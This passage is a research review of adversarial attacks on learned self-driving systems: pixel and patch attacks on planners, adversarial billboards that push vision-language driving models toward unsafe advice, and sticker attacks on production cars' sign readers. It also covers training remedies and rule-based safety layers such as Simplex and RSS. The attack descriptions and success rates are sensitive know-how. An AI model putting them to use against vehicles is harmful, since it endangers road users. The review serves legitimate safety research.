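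Two of the GTRS planners also predict whether each candidate path would lead to a collision or leave the road. These predictions come from the same image features as the rest of the score, so an altered image can distort them too. None of the planners that Bouzidi and colleagues examined has a separate geometric test that checks the chosen path before it reaches the controls.

### Four planners under attack

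Bouzidi and colleagues built an attack called DERAIL and tested it on DiffusionDrive and three GTRS planners. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives from Singapore and several American cities. The planner proposes a path for each recorded scene, a simulated car follows it, and the software records any collision that would be the car's fault.

In the pixel test, DERAIL altered only the front camera's image, by at most 8/255 per value, and computed a new pattern for every scene. In the patch test, it computed one pattern per drive and pasted it onto the nearest vehicle in the image, at half that vehicle's height and width. The patch test included only scenes with a suitable vehicle 5 to 10 metres away, so it has its own baseline. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a collision.

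| Planner | Pixel test: unaltered | Pixel test: altered | Patch test: no patch | Patch test: random patch | Patch test: DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Altering the pixels caused far more collisions in all four planners. GTRS-DP also left the road in 60.4% of scenes, up from 3.5%. GTRS-Dense held up best, although it has the longest list of candidates and so presumably the most near-ties. The length of the list therefore cannot be the main source of the weakness.

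The patch results vary much more between models. A patch with a computed pattern raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate about tenfold, to 13.6% of scenes, but barely changed GTRS-DP's. A random patch, used as a control, had little effect, which shows that DiffusionDrive's crashes depended on the computed pattern and not just on an odd square on the back of a car.

The direction of a change mattered more than its size, as expected from the arithmetic of gradients. Three attacks on DiffusionDrive had the same limit on how much they could change each pixel. The one designed to scramble the model's internal image features left its collision rate at 1.0%. The one designed to maximise its training error raised the rate to 21.0%, and DERAIL, which was designed directly to produce dangerous paths, raised it to 38.4%. On two of the drives, Bouzidi and colleagues compared each attack's gradients with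 the direction that would produce a collision. The average similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.35 and 0.50 for DERAIL and close to zero for the attack on training error.

Larger image changes caused more collisions only up to a point. On a smaller set of scenes, GTRS-Aug collided in 11% of cases with unaltered images, 30% when changes were limited to 2/255, 51% at 8/255, and 54% at both 16/255 and 32/255. Perhaps by then the attack had already made the model choose a path that would crash in most scenes where its list included one.

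Bouzidi and colleagues also report attack success rates, counting an attack as successful if it lowers the planner's overall score at all. By that standard, altered pixels succeeded on every planner 100% of the time, but the random patch also succeeded 42% to 55% of the time, even though it caused almost no extra collisions.

DERAIL needs full access to the planner, including its weights, which an attacker on the street would not normally have. Bouzidi and colleagues also overlaid each patch digitally, with no printing, glare or dirt, and tested it on the same drive they had computed it for. The 13.6% figure therefore applies only to an attacker who knows both the model and the route.

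NAVSIM also does not run in a closed loop, where an attack would have to keep working as the view changed. A result from Bouzidi and colleagues suggests that an attack could do this. DiffusionDrive still collided in 34.7% of scenes when they applied one fixed pattern to every frame, compared with 44.3% when they tailored the pattern to each frame of the same drives.

### When the car keeps driving

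Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked the driving model SimLingo in a closed loop, altering one camera frame in ten as it drove ten Bench2Drive routes in CARLA. SimLingo completed every route without the attack, but under attack it completed 17.3% of the distance on average, collided 1.5 times per route and got stuck on 60% of the routes. Altering occasional frames was enough because the effects compounded, as an imitation policy's own small errors do.

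A car can fail to complete its route without driving dangerously. Another attack in the same comparison only shifted the image's colours in natural-looking ways, and it left SimLingo stuck on all ten routes without any collisions. Zeng and colleagues distinguish such freezing from steering off the road, which their own method caused much more often.

The closed-loop test did not include random changes of the same strength as a control, so some of the damage may come from SimLingo's sensitivity to any unfamiliar image. The method also needed gradients from the model's image-processing layers and took about 6.7 seconds on a powerful graphics card to alter one image. That is too slow for a car in traffic, though a simulator can be paused while the method runs. Zeng and colleagues suggest preparing patterns in advance and printing them, but they have not tested this.

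In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA driving simulator to put patterns on advertising panels, where a real attacker could plausibly place them. They tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three models that describe the scene in words and recommend an action. The attack used only the models' answers to trial images.

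In one scene, the car approached a pedestrian at 30 km/h, and a bus shelter beside the crossing had a pattern on it. In the other, the car passed a billboard at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right. The attack was meant to make the models recommend accelerating at the crossing and turning right at the barrier.

| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, with patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
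|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The figures are shares of sampled frames. The unsafe-advice figures combine both scenes, and the pedestrian figures come from the crossing. The patches hid the pedestrian in some frames, but LeapVAD also recommended accelerating in frames where it mentioned the pedestrian. At the crossing, it gave unsafe advice in 68.4% of frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2%. These add up to more than 100%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of frames.

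The wrong advice also lasted an average of three to four seconds at a time. Fernandez and colleagues sampled a frame every half second, and unsafe frames came in unbroken runs that averaged 6 to 8. A car at 85 km/h covers at least 70 metres in three to four seconds. A filter that acted only on advice repeated over several frames would have accepted the bad advice.

Fernandez and colleagues call the experiments closed-loop, but they scored the models' recommendations on sampled frames and did not count crashes. A car might also have a planner that ignores an absurd recommendation. The researchers did not compare the computed patterns with random ones or ordinary advertisements, so the computed pattern's contribution is less certain than in DERAIL's patch test. An arbitrary bright poster probably would not have had the same effect, because the target was precise, such as a right turn into a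 barrier.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker who does not know which model a car runs can compute a pattern for a different model and try it on the car. Bouzidi and colleagues found that DERAIL's patterns mostly did not carry over between models. They had almost no effect when moved between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, which process images at different resolutions with different networks. Patterns carried over weakly within the GTRS family, whose members share more of their design. One made for GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's driving score from 0.86 to 0.78.

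Patterns for the language-based drivers carried over much better. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested each of the same three models on patches made for the other two. Across both scenes, a patch succeeded 72% to 86% of the time on the model it was made for and 58% to 74% of the time on the others. They attribute about four fifths of the weakness to the part of each model that encodes images. They say two of the three encoders derive from CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, and the third is closely related to it.

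This fits the idea that some attacks exploit features that several models have learned, while others exploit weaknesses specific to one model. It supports that idea only weakly, because the two groups also used very different patterns. A large, visible billboard designed to work under varying light is more likely to still work on a different model than a faint pattern tuned to individual pixels. The sample is also small, with five runs per combination in each scene.

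Zeng and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Images altered to fool SimLingo led TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++, into a violation 12.8% of the time. Images altered to fool TransFuser led SimLingo into one 46.7% of the time, but the attack may not be the cause of many of those violations. The colour-shifting method succeeded on SimLingo 25% to 32% of the time when aimed at SimLingo itself, but 45% of the time when aimed at TransFuser, probably because the images prepared for TransFuser were already unfamiliar to SimLingo.

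### Traffic signs and cars on sale

Tests on commercial cars better show what an outsider can achieve. Morgulis and colleagues reported in 2019 that printed speed-limit signs, computed on their own classifiers, had fooled a production car's sign reader as the car drove past. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how general such results are by trying to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models from 2023 and 2024. They used three published types of sticker attack, each computed on two publicly available detectors, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

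Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original studies had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over to other models. Both successes made the same car miss stop signs, though it still read the altered speed-limit signs correctly. One came from a method that had carried over only 18.9% of the time in its original study, while the method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars. Published success rates were therefore poor predictors of which car would be vulnerable.

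Part of the explanation seems to be that many cars store a sign's location. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed its former location. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign after a single clear detection.

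Suppose a car approaching a sign has five chances to detect it and keeps the sign in memory after one detection. If an attack has a 50% chance of working each time, independently of the others, the chance of hiding the sign all five times is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants to fake a sign, since one false detection is enough. The chance of at least one false detection in five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

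Wang and colleagues applied a similar formula to measurements of printed attacks on known detectors. One attack hid a stop sign in an average of 56.8% of frames but, with the car's memory taken into account, would have hidden it on only 6.6% of approaches. The attack worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres, where the car would have registered the sign. A different method, used on detectors it had not been computed for, had an estimated success rate of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one. The formula treats successive moments as independent, but an attack that has just worked is likely to work again a moment later, so hiding a sign may be somewhat easier than these estimates suggest.

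Memory cannot explain every failed attack. The one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that the attacks fooled had it. The test conditions also favoured the cars. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety, so the last 50 metres took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph that distance would take less than four, which would give a car far fewer chances to register the sign. The researchers ran each combination only three times, and they judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display, without testing whether the car would have stopped.

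## The case for better training as the main remedy

Missing examples, compounding errors, shortcuts and brittle features all arise from how a policy is trained, so the most direct remedy is to change the training. Supporters of this view doubt that hand-written rules could fix these problems. Suppose the right action can depend on 20 yes-or-no facts about a scene, such as whether the lane line is solid, whether a van is blocking the lane and whether someone is standing behind the van. These facts combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, and a rule written for one combination may be wrong for another. Training might instead teach the policy general concepts, such as occupied space, that apply to scenes nobody anticipated.

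Tesla is a prominent advocate of this approach, and its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, made the case for it in a post in October 2025. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) summarises his view that driving is a problem for one neural network, not for countless engineers writing rules. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a blog essay that reproduces his points, adds that human values are very hard to codify and easier to learn from data. He also argues that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined, and that a single network handles rare events more easily.

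Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, makes a similar case. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that one model has to generalise, because building a separate network for every application would overload the company. Wayve has driven in more than 500 cities without tuning its software for each one, according to a 2026 funding announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor. That breadth is impressive, but the number of cities does not measure how often a human had to take over, and a short visit to a city includes few rare events.

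### Practice at recovering

Ross and colleagues' remedy for compounding errors needs a demonstrator to label the situations the policy reaches. A simulator and a planning program can replace the demonstrator.

OpenDriveLab's *Learning to Drive via Real-World Simulation at Scale* describes SimScale, a method that takes a recorded scene, moves the car off its recorded path over a short period, and simulates how the surrounding traffic responds. A program generates a good path from the new position, either by recovering from the displacement or by planning afresh. The path and simulated camera images form a new training example. The software chooses the displacements, so training on them prepares the policy for its own mistakes only if those mistakes resemble the displacements.

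*DriveZero* (2026) measured what such data add on NAVSIM-v2, a later version of the benchmark used in the DERAIL attacks. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that this version tests whether a planner can recover by rendering new camera views from positions off the recorded path. Adding SimScale data raised DriveZero's combined score from 51.5 to 57.1. Recovery improved, with the score in the harder second stage rising by 8.3 points, but the first-stage score fell by 1.8 points.

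*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* also simulates alternative paths, but uses them to train two additions to an existing driving system. The first generates several corrected versions of the system's plan, and the second predicts each one's long-term outcome and picks the best. The second runs while the car drives, so it is close to a runtime check that engineers have trained instead of written.

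### More weight on critical scenes

Developers can also make rare scenes count for more in training. Suppose a policy has an error of 1 on a scene that makes up one in 100,000 training frames, and an error of 0.01 on everything else. The rare scene contributes about 0.1% of the total error, but it would contribute about half if developers raised its share to one frame in 100.

Post-training applies this idea to a policy that can already drive. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent examples. TakeVLA trains on moments when an expert had to take over, with language labels for the period just before each takeover, so that the model learns to anticipate the hazard. R2SE finds the scenes that its general model handles badly, refines the model on them with reinforcement learning, and switches between the general and specialised versions while driving.

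On Bench2Drive, TakeVLA completed 73.7% of routes successfully, compared with 67.3% for SimLingo, which also uses one camera and language labels. TakeVLA's success rate was 91.7% in emergency-braking scenes, ten points above SimLingo's, but three points below SimLingo's in overtaking scenes. R2SE completed 69.5% of routes, compared with 67.3% for TransFuser++, which has the same sensors. These are useful gains on known weaknesses, but the benchmark contains familiar kinds of scene, so they are weaker evidence about scenes that no developer has identified as critical.

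### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can remove shortcuts that imitation learning encourages, such as changing lanes at every traffic cone. In a simulator that sometimes puts a cone beside a clear lane, a policy with this habit will make needless lane changes, occasionally into other cars, and lose reward. This works only if the simulator includes such scenes, so developers must vary the right features of the simulated scenes.

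Self-play reduces the need to script traffic. Copies of the policy control the other vehicles, so merges and standoffs become harder as the policy improves. But the copies may settle on conventions that human drivers do not share, and self-play does not generate hazards such as a mattress on the motorway or a wall painted to look like a road.

*DriveZero* includes DriveRL, a planner trained with reinforcement learning. DriveRL scored 95.8 on the first version of NAVSIM, above the human drivers' 94.8, when it received the true positions of objects instead of camera images. The higher score does not mean that it drove more safely than people, because the score also rewards progress. For a drive with no at-fault collision and no departure from the road, the score is (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12. A driver who gets 0.875 for progress and full marks for everything else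 scores 0.948, which matches the human result. A planner can beat such a driver only by getting further during the four-second test.

Familiar locations may also inflate camera-based models' scores on this benchmark. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the benchmark's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Models trained on the standard data even predicted road geometry that no camera could see. At places no training drive had passed, these models did no better than models trained on a geographically separate set.

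### Planners in new cities

*Shift & Drift* is a stronger test of reinforcement learning because it puts planners in cities where they never trained. Researchers from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities converted drone recordings of real traffic into 1,182 scenarios: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 101 in Berlin and 180 in San Francisco. In each, the planner takes over a recorded car for 15 seconds. The streets have far more pedestrians and cyclists than the planners' training data, which came from North America and Singapore.

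The score combines safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and a serious safety violation reduces it to zero. The benchmark loosens several of the usual limits because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under them. The table gives results with the surrounding traffic replayed exactly as recorded.

| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | New cities | Progress compared with human, new cities | Scenarios without an at-fault collision, new cities |
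|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.2% | 89.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 48.7% | 78.9% |
| PLUTO | Imitation with rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39.1% | 89.0% |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36.2% | 86.0% |
| Recorded human | | 96.4 | 90.7 | 99.1% | 100% |

CaRL lost 23% of its score in the new cities, while the three imitation planners lost 58% to 60%. Its lead over the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, came from making more progress, since the two had the same share of scenarios without an at-fault collision. PDM-Closed covered at least a fifth of the human driver's distance in only 67% of scenarios, compared with 91% for CaRL.

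The average also depends heavily on Sindelfingen, where PDM-Closed scored 27.2 and CaRL 73.5. Giving each city equal weight reduces CaRL's lead from 24.5 points to 17.5, and in Munich the two planners were almost level, at 57.6 and 57.0. When simulated traffic could react to the car, CaRL still had the best overall score, at 70.3, but PLUTO came closer, at 63.0. CaRL avoided at-fault collisions in 84.4% of these scenarios, and PDM-Closed in 90.1%. Reinforcement learning therefore produced a planner that copes better with new streets but is no better than rules at avoiding collisions.

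The benchmark's other test disturbs the car's motion by adding noise to the planner's acceleration and steering commands. Independent noise changes at random at every step. Drifting noise pushes in roughly the same direction for about half a second, as a crosswind might. The update rule for the drifting noise x is:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 2xₖΔt + σ√Δt εₖ

Here Δt is the length of a step, σ sets the strength of the disturbance, and εₖ is a new random number. The middle term pulls the disturbance back towards zero. At the strongest setting, σ is 1.5 for acceleration (in metres per second squared) and 0.3 for steering rate (in radians per second).

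| Planner | Familiar cities, no noise | Independent noise | Drifting noise | New cities, drifting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 68.6 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 40.9 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 30.0 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 23.1 |

The drifting noise is typically about half as large as the independent noise at any given moment, yet it degraded every planner's driving more. Errors in the same direction accumulate before the planner can correct them. In one example, Diffusion Planner slid out of its lane and into oncoming traffic over several seconds, while CaRL stayed centred. The imitation planners' training had included recovering from displaced positions, but this did not give them CaRL's resilience.

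*Shift & Drift* suggests three reasons for CaRL's results: random exploration during training made it practise recovery, it encountered both replayed and reactive traffic, and its reward closely matched the benchmark's score. The last reason makes the comparison somewhat unfair to planners trained to copy humans. The test included only one reinforcement-learning planner, so the results cannot show which of these reasons mattered. All five planners received accurate object positions, so none had to detect a pedestrian in an image.

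### General knowledge from language models

So far, pretraining on images and text has not reliably improved driving in unfamiliar scenes. On Fail2Drive's changed routes, the harmonic mean fell by 23.1% for SimLingo, which has a language model, and by 16.5% for TransFuser++, which does not. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that such pretraining alone does not necessarily help a driving model generalise. The comparison is imperfect because TransFuser++ also has lidar.

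Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo on Bench2Drive with and without written reasoning to test whether it helps. Generating text improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a tiny network to predict, frame by frame, when SimLingo should generate text before acting. The success rate rose from 67.3% to 76.2%, with SimLingo generating text on only about a fifth of frames.

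That change did little for generalisation. On Fail2Drive, the new version, BLUE, raised SimLingo's harmonic mean on changed routes from 62.2 to 65.6, but it also improved on standard routes, and the relative drop from standard to changed routes stayed at about 23%. Turning off the text does not remove what a model learned in pretraining, so the value of pretraining remains less certain.

### Training against an adversary

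Ordinary training minimises the average of the harm L(x) over the training inputs. Adversarial training minimises the average of the maximum of L(x + d) over the set D of changes an attacker can make. At each step, an attack searches for the change that does the most harm under the current policy, and training then adjusts the policy to handle it. This discourages reliance on brittle features, but a search of ten gradient steps means each training step takes about eleven times as much computation. Ilyas and colleagues also found that brittle features carry real information, so a policy that ignores them may do worse on ordinary images. And training against faint pixel changes does not necessarily protect the policy from a printed patch, which lies outside that D.

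An adversary can also control other vehicles instead of pixels. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports that a driving policy trained only on replayed traffic crashed in 18.65% of normal scenarios and 40.31% of adversarial ones. The paper's method reduced the crash rate by 26% relative to an existing form of adversarial training, and reached the same performance thresholds with 59% of the training steps. The method generates only dangerous situations that a driver could escape, and selects among them according to the policy's current chance of success. A policy learns little from a crash that no driver could avoid, such as when another car cuts in too late, and it may just learn to drive slowly everywhere.

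Adversarial training can make a policy too cautious. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compared policies trained with two adversarial methods, SAGE and the older CAT, in normal traffic. The CAT policy drove 22% more slowly than the SAGE policy and completed 67% of its route on average, compared with 77% for SAGE. It was no safer, with a collision rate of 18% compared with 16% for SAGE, a difference well within the margin of error. The choice of adversarial method thus affects ordinary driving as well as performance under attack. Both methods train policies on adversarial traffic, not altered images, so these gains do not address attacks such as DERAIL.

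### Progress on unfamiliar routes

Later scores on Fail2Drive allow a more direct test of whether better-trained models generalise better. The table adds scores for newer models, most of them from Ling and colleagues' comparison, to the earlier result for TransFuser++. AutoMoT's figures come from *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). All the models drive from sensors, without added rules.

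| Model | Success rate, standard | Success rate, changed | Harmonic mean, standard to changed | Relative change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 80.8 to 67.5 | −16.5% |
| AutoMoT | 73.0% | 55.0% | 76.2 to 61.6 | −19.2% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 75.2 to 65.5 | −12.9% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 84.8 to 65.6 | −22.7% |
| TransFuser v6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 91.7 to 74.8 | −18.4% |
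| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 85.3 to 74.9 | −12.2% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 93.3 to 78.3 | −16.0% |

The best score on changed routes has risen from 67.5 for TransFuser++ to 78.3 for BridgeDrive. That was still the highest score for a model driving alone in Huang and colleagues' comparison of November 2026. Much of the rise came from training. Nguyen and colleagues produced TransFuser v6 by narrowing the gap between what the teacher and the learner could see, and BridgeDrive adds a different planner to TransFuser v6's perception network.

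But both TransFuser++ and BridgeDrive lose about 16% when the route changes. From TransFuser++ to the newer BridgeDrive, the failure rate on standard routes fell by about three quarters, from 21.5% to 5%. On changed routes it fell by just over a third, from 38.9% to 25%. The gap between the two rates therefore grew from 17.4 percentage points to 20. Better training has made these models much more reliable in familiar scenes and somewhat more reliable in unfamiliar ones, but it has not reduced the drop in performance that an unfamiliar change causes.

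BevAD is the best evidence that performance on changed routes could improve. It uses only cameras and trails TransFuser v6 by more than six points on standard routes, but matches it on changed ones. Its loss of 12.2% is small for a model that drives this well, though with 100 pairs of routes, a difference of a few points between models could be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues obtained larger gains without retraining the driving models. They added written routines to each model for tasks such as merging and passing obstacles, along with a small language model that proposes when to use them. Before they revised the system on any Fail2Drive routes, it raised AutoMoT's success rate, averaged over standard and changed routes, from 64% to 82%, and SimLingo's from 67.2% to 80%. They also gave SimLingo a perception module with lidar, which probably accounts for some of its improvement. AutoMoT's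 sensors stayed the same, so its 18-point gain is hard to reconcile with the view that the main remedy must be training the driving model.

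## The case for explicit rules that bound the learned driver

Driving well is hard to specify, but the conditions for avoiding a collision can often be stated briefly. Nobody has written down how to read a cyclist's glance or when to squeeze past a double-parked van. Whether a car can stop before it reaches an obstacle, however, depends on little more than its speed, brakes, reaction time and distance from the obstacle. Supporters of runtime rules therefore let the learned model drive, but add a small component that can overrule it and is simple enough for engineers to check in full.

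A rule that only excludes actions can ignore most of the facts of a situation. The stopping rule, for example, is the same for a mattress, a horse and a van. This partly answers the objection that a million combinations of facts would need a million rules, because that objection applies to rules that choose the right action. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the conditions learned drivers violate are usually neither hidden nor subtle, and that the drivers lack anything to enforce them.

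### The limits of test driving

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, add a statistical argument. The three worked at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of driving and assume the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer, or one per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, about 150 times the 200 million driverless miles Waymo has reported.

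Even driving that distance would not prove a car safe. A car that causes one fatal accident per billion hours on average has about a 37% chance of causing none in its first billion, so a clean record could easily be luck. Any change to the planning software might also introduce a new failure, so the test driving would have to start again. Simulation does not avoid the problem, because a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one driving policy may be wrong about the next policy's unusual behaviour.

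Much of this argument depends on the thousandfold target. By the same calculation, testing whether a car matches human drivers takes about 30 million miles, which Waymo passed long ago. The point about software changes is harder to answer, and it favours rules because developers can retrain the driving model every month without changing a stopping rule they have already verified.

People who favor explicit rules can still pursue better training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) note in *Driving The Long Tail* that a model's error typically falls with the amount of data raised to a power of 0.1 or less. At 0.1, cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in a million would take 10⁴⁰ times as much data. They propose more selective training instead. A software agent looks for a kind of scene that the model reliably gets wrong, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic, then collects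 or generates many variations for the model to learn from.

### A simple component in charge of a complex one

The idea of bounding complex software with simple software is older than learned driving. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, whose Simplex architecture switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. If engineers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a much faster program, they can still use the fast one if they check its output.

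Checking that 10,000 items are in order takes 9,999 comparisons, while sorting them with bubble sort may take about 50 million. A faulty program could return the wrong items in the right order, so Sha's design lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. If the fast program returns a wrong order or runs out of time, bubble sort sorts them instead, so the combined system always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is.

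Control software is harder to check because a steering command, unlike a sorted list, has no simple test of correctness. Sha proposes testing the state that the command would lead to. The system accepts the command only if the simple controller could still recover from that state. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years.

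The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and the simple component runs on time and works correctly despite the faults the designers have allowed for. A second complex controller would not be enough. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 paper, Foo summarises Sha's finding that reliability depends on a simple, reliable core, not on how many different versions of the software there are.

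Koopman and Wagner (2016) proposed a similar division for self-driving cars in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. In their monitor/actuator design, the actuator contains the complex driving functions and the monitor contains simpler safety functions that test what the actuator does. They thought the driving algorithms themselves would be very difficult to certify, but that engineers could apply existing methods for safety-critical software with this division.

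### Rule-based stacks in production cars

NVIDIA has adopted this kind of design in its driving software. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end learned system running beside a "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In *For Robotaxis, Safety Must Be Built In, Not Bolted On* (2026), NVIDIA says that AI models can match human driving but that regulators also want proof that a car never operates outside the limits its designers set. NVIDIA addresses this with a layer of deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking.

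Ars Technica's *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes’ advanced new driver assist* quotes Mercedes-Benz's chief software officer, Magnus Östberg, as saying that the company's driving stack is no longer rule-based. According to the article, however, a rules-based guardrail catches mistakes in the learned model's path before the car drives it.

Accounts of the second system differ, though. George reports in *I Tried Mercedes' Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving. It Handles City Streets* that a Mercedes manager said the car runs two AI models in parallel. The manager may have been imprecise, but the difference matters because Sha's argument does not apply to a pair of learned models.

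Mercedes-Benz has not committed to one approach either. Its page on *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, the city-driving system it developed with NVIDIA for Western markets, also lists Wayve as a partner for another model. The company plans to launch the system in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027. Kani's article gives no figures for how often the classical stack overrules the learned one, so these statements are evidence of adoption but not yet of benefit.

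Mobileye divides the work in a similar way. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports an example from the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, in which a police officer blocks the lane and signals to the car. A fast safety layer keeps the car from hitting the officer, but the car needs a slower layer that interprets the scene to work out that it should wait or take another route rather than overtake the officer. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* describes four types of error that the company's safety architecture addresses. One type is planning errors, which Mobileye assigns to a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

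### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot stop them from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore set a more limited goal, which is that the car should never cause a crash and should compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They based RSS on the legal duty of care and on five common-sense rules:

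1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on priority when another driver fails to yield.
4. Allow for road users who may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the rear car is travelling at speed v and the front car at speed w when the front car brakes as hard as the rules assume it can, at rate c. The rear car takes time t to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a until then. It covers vt + ½at² in that time and reaches a speed of v + at. It then brakes at rate b, which is less than c, and needs another (v + at)² / 2b to stop. The front car covers w² / 2c before it stops. The rear car must start at least this far behind:

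d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − w² / 2c

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The formula compares only the stopping points, which is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both cars stop, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the four terms are 10, 0.4, 57.8 and 25 metres. So d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, which is slightly more than a two-second gap. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the distance depends on each.

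| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 83 m |

RSS defines a gap smaller than d as dangerous and requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes is by induction. The car starts from a safe gap, which must become unsafe before a crash can happen. At that moment the car has exactly enough room for the proper response, which either restores a safe gap or brings the car to a halt without a crash. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again.

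The car can also calculate a separate upper limit on its acceleration for each of the other vehicles, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. This keeps the amount of computation manageable in heavy traffic. The approach works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that never conflict. If the car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

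*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the lengthwise part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves that no collisions occur in the model. Few claims about a learned driver have this kind of support. The paper also turns the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

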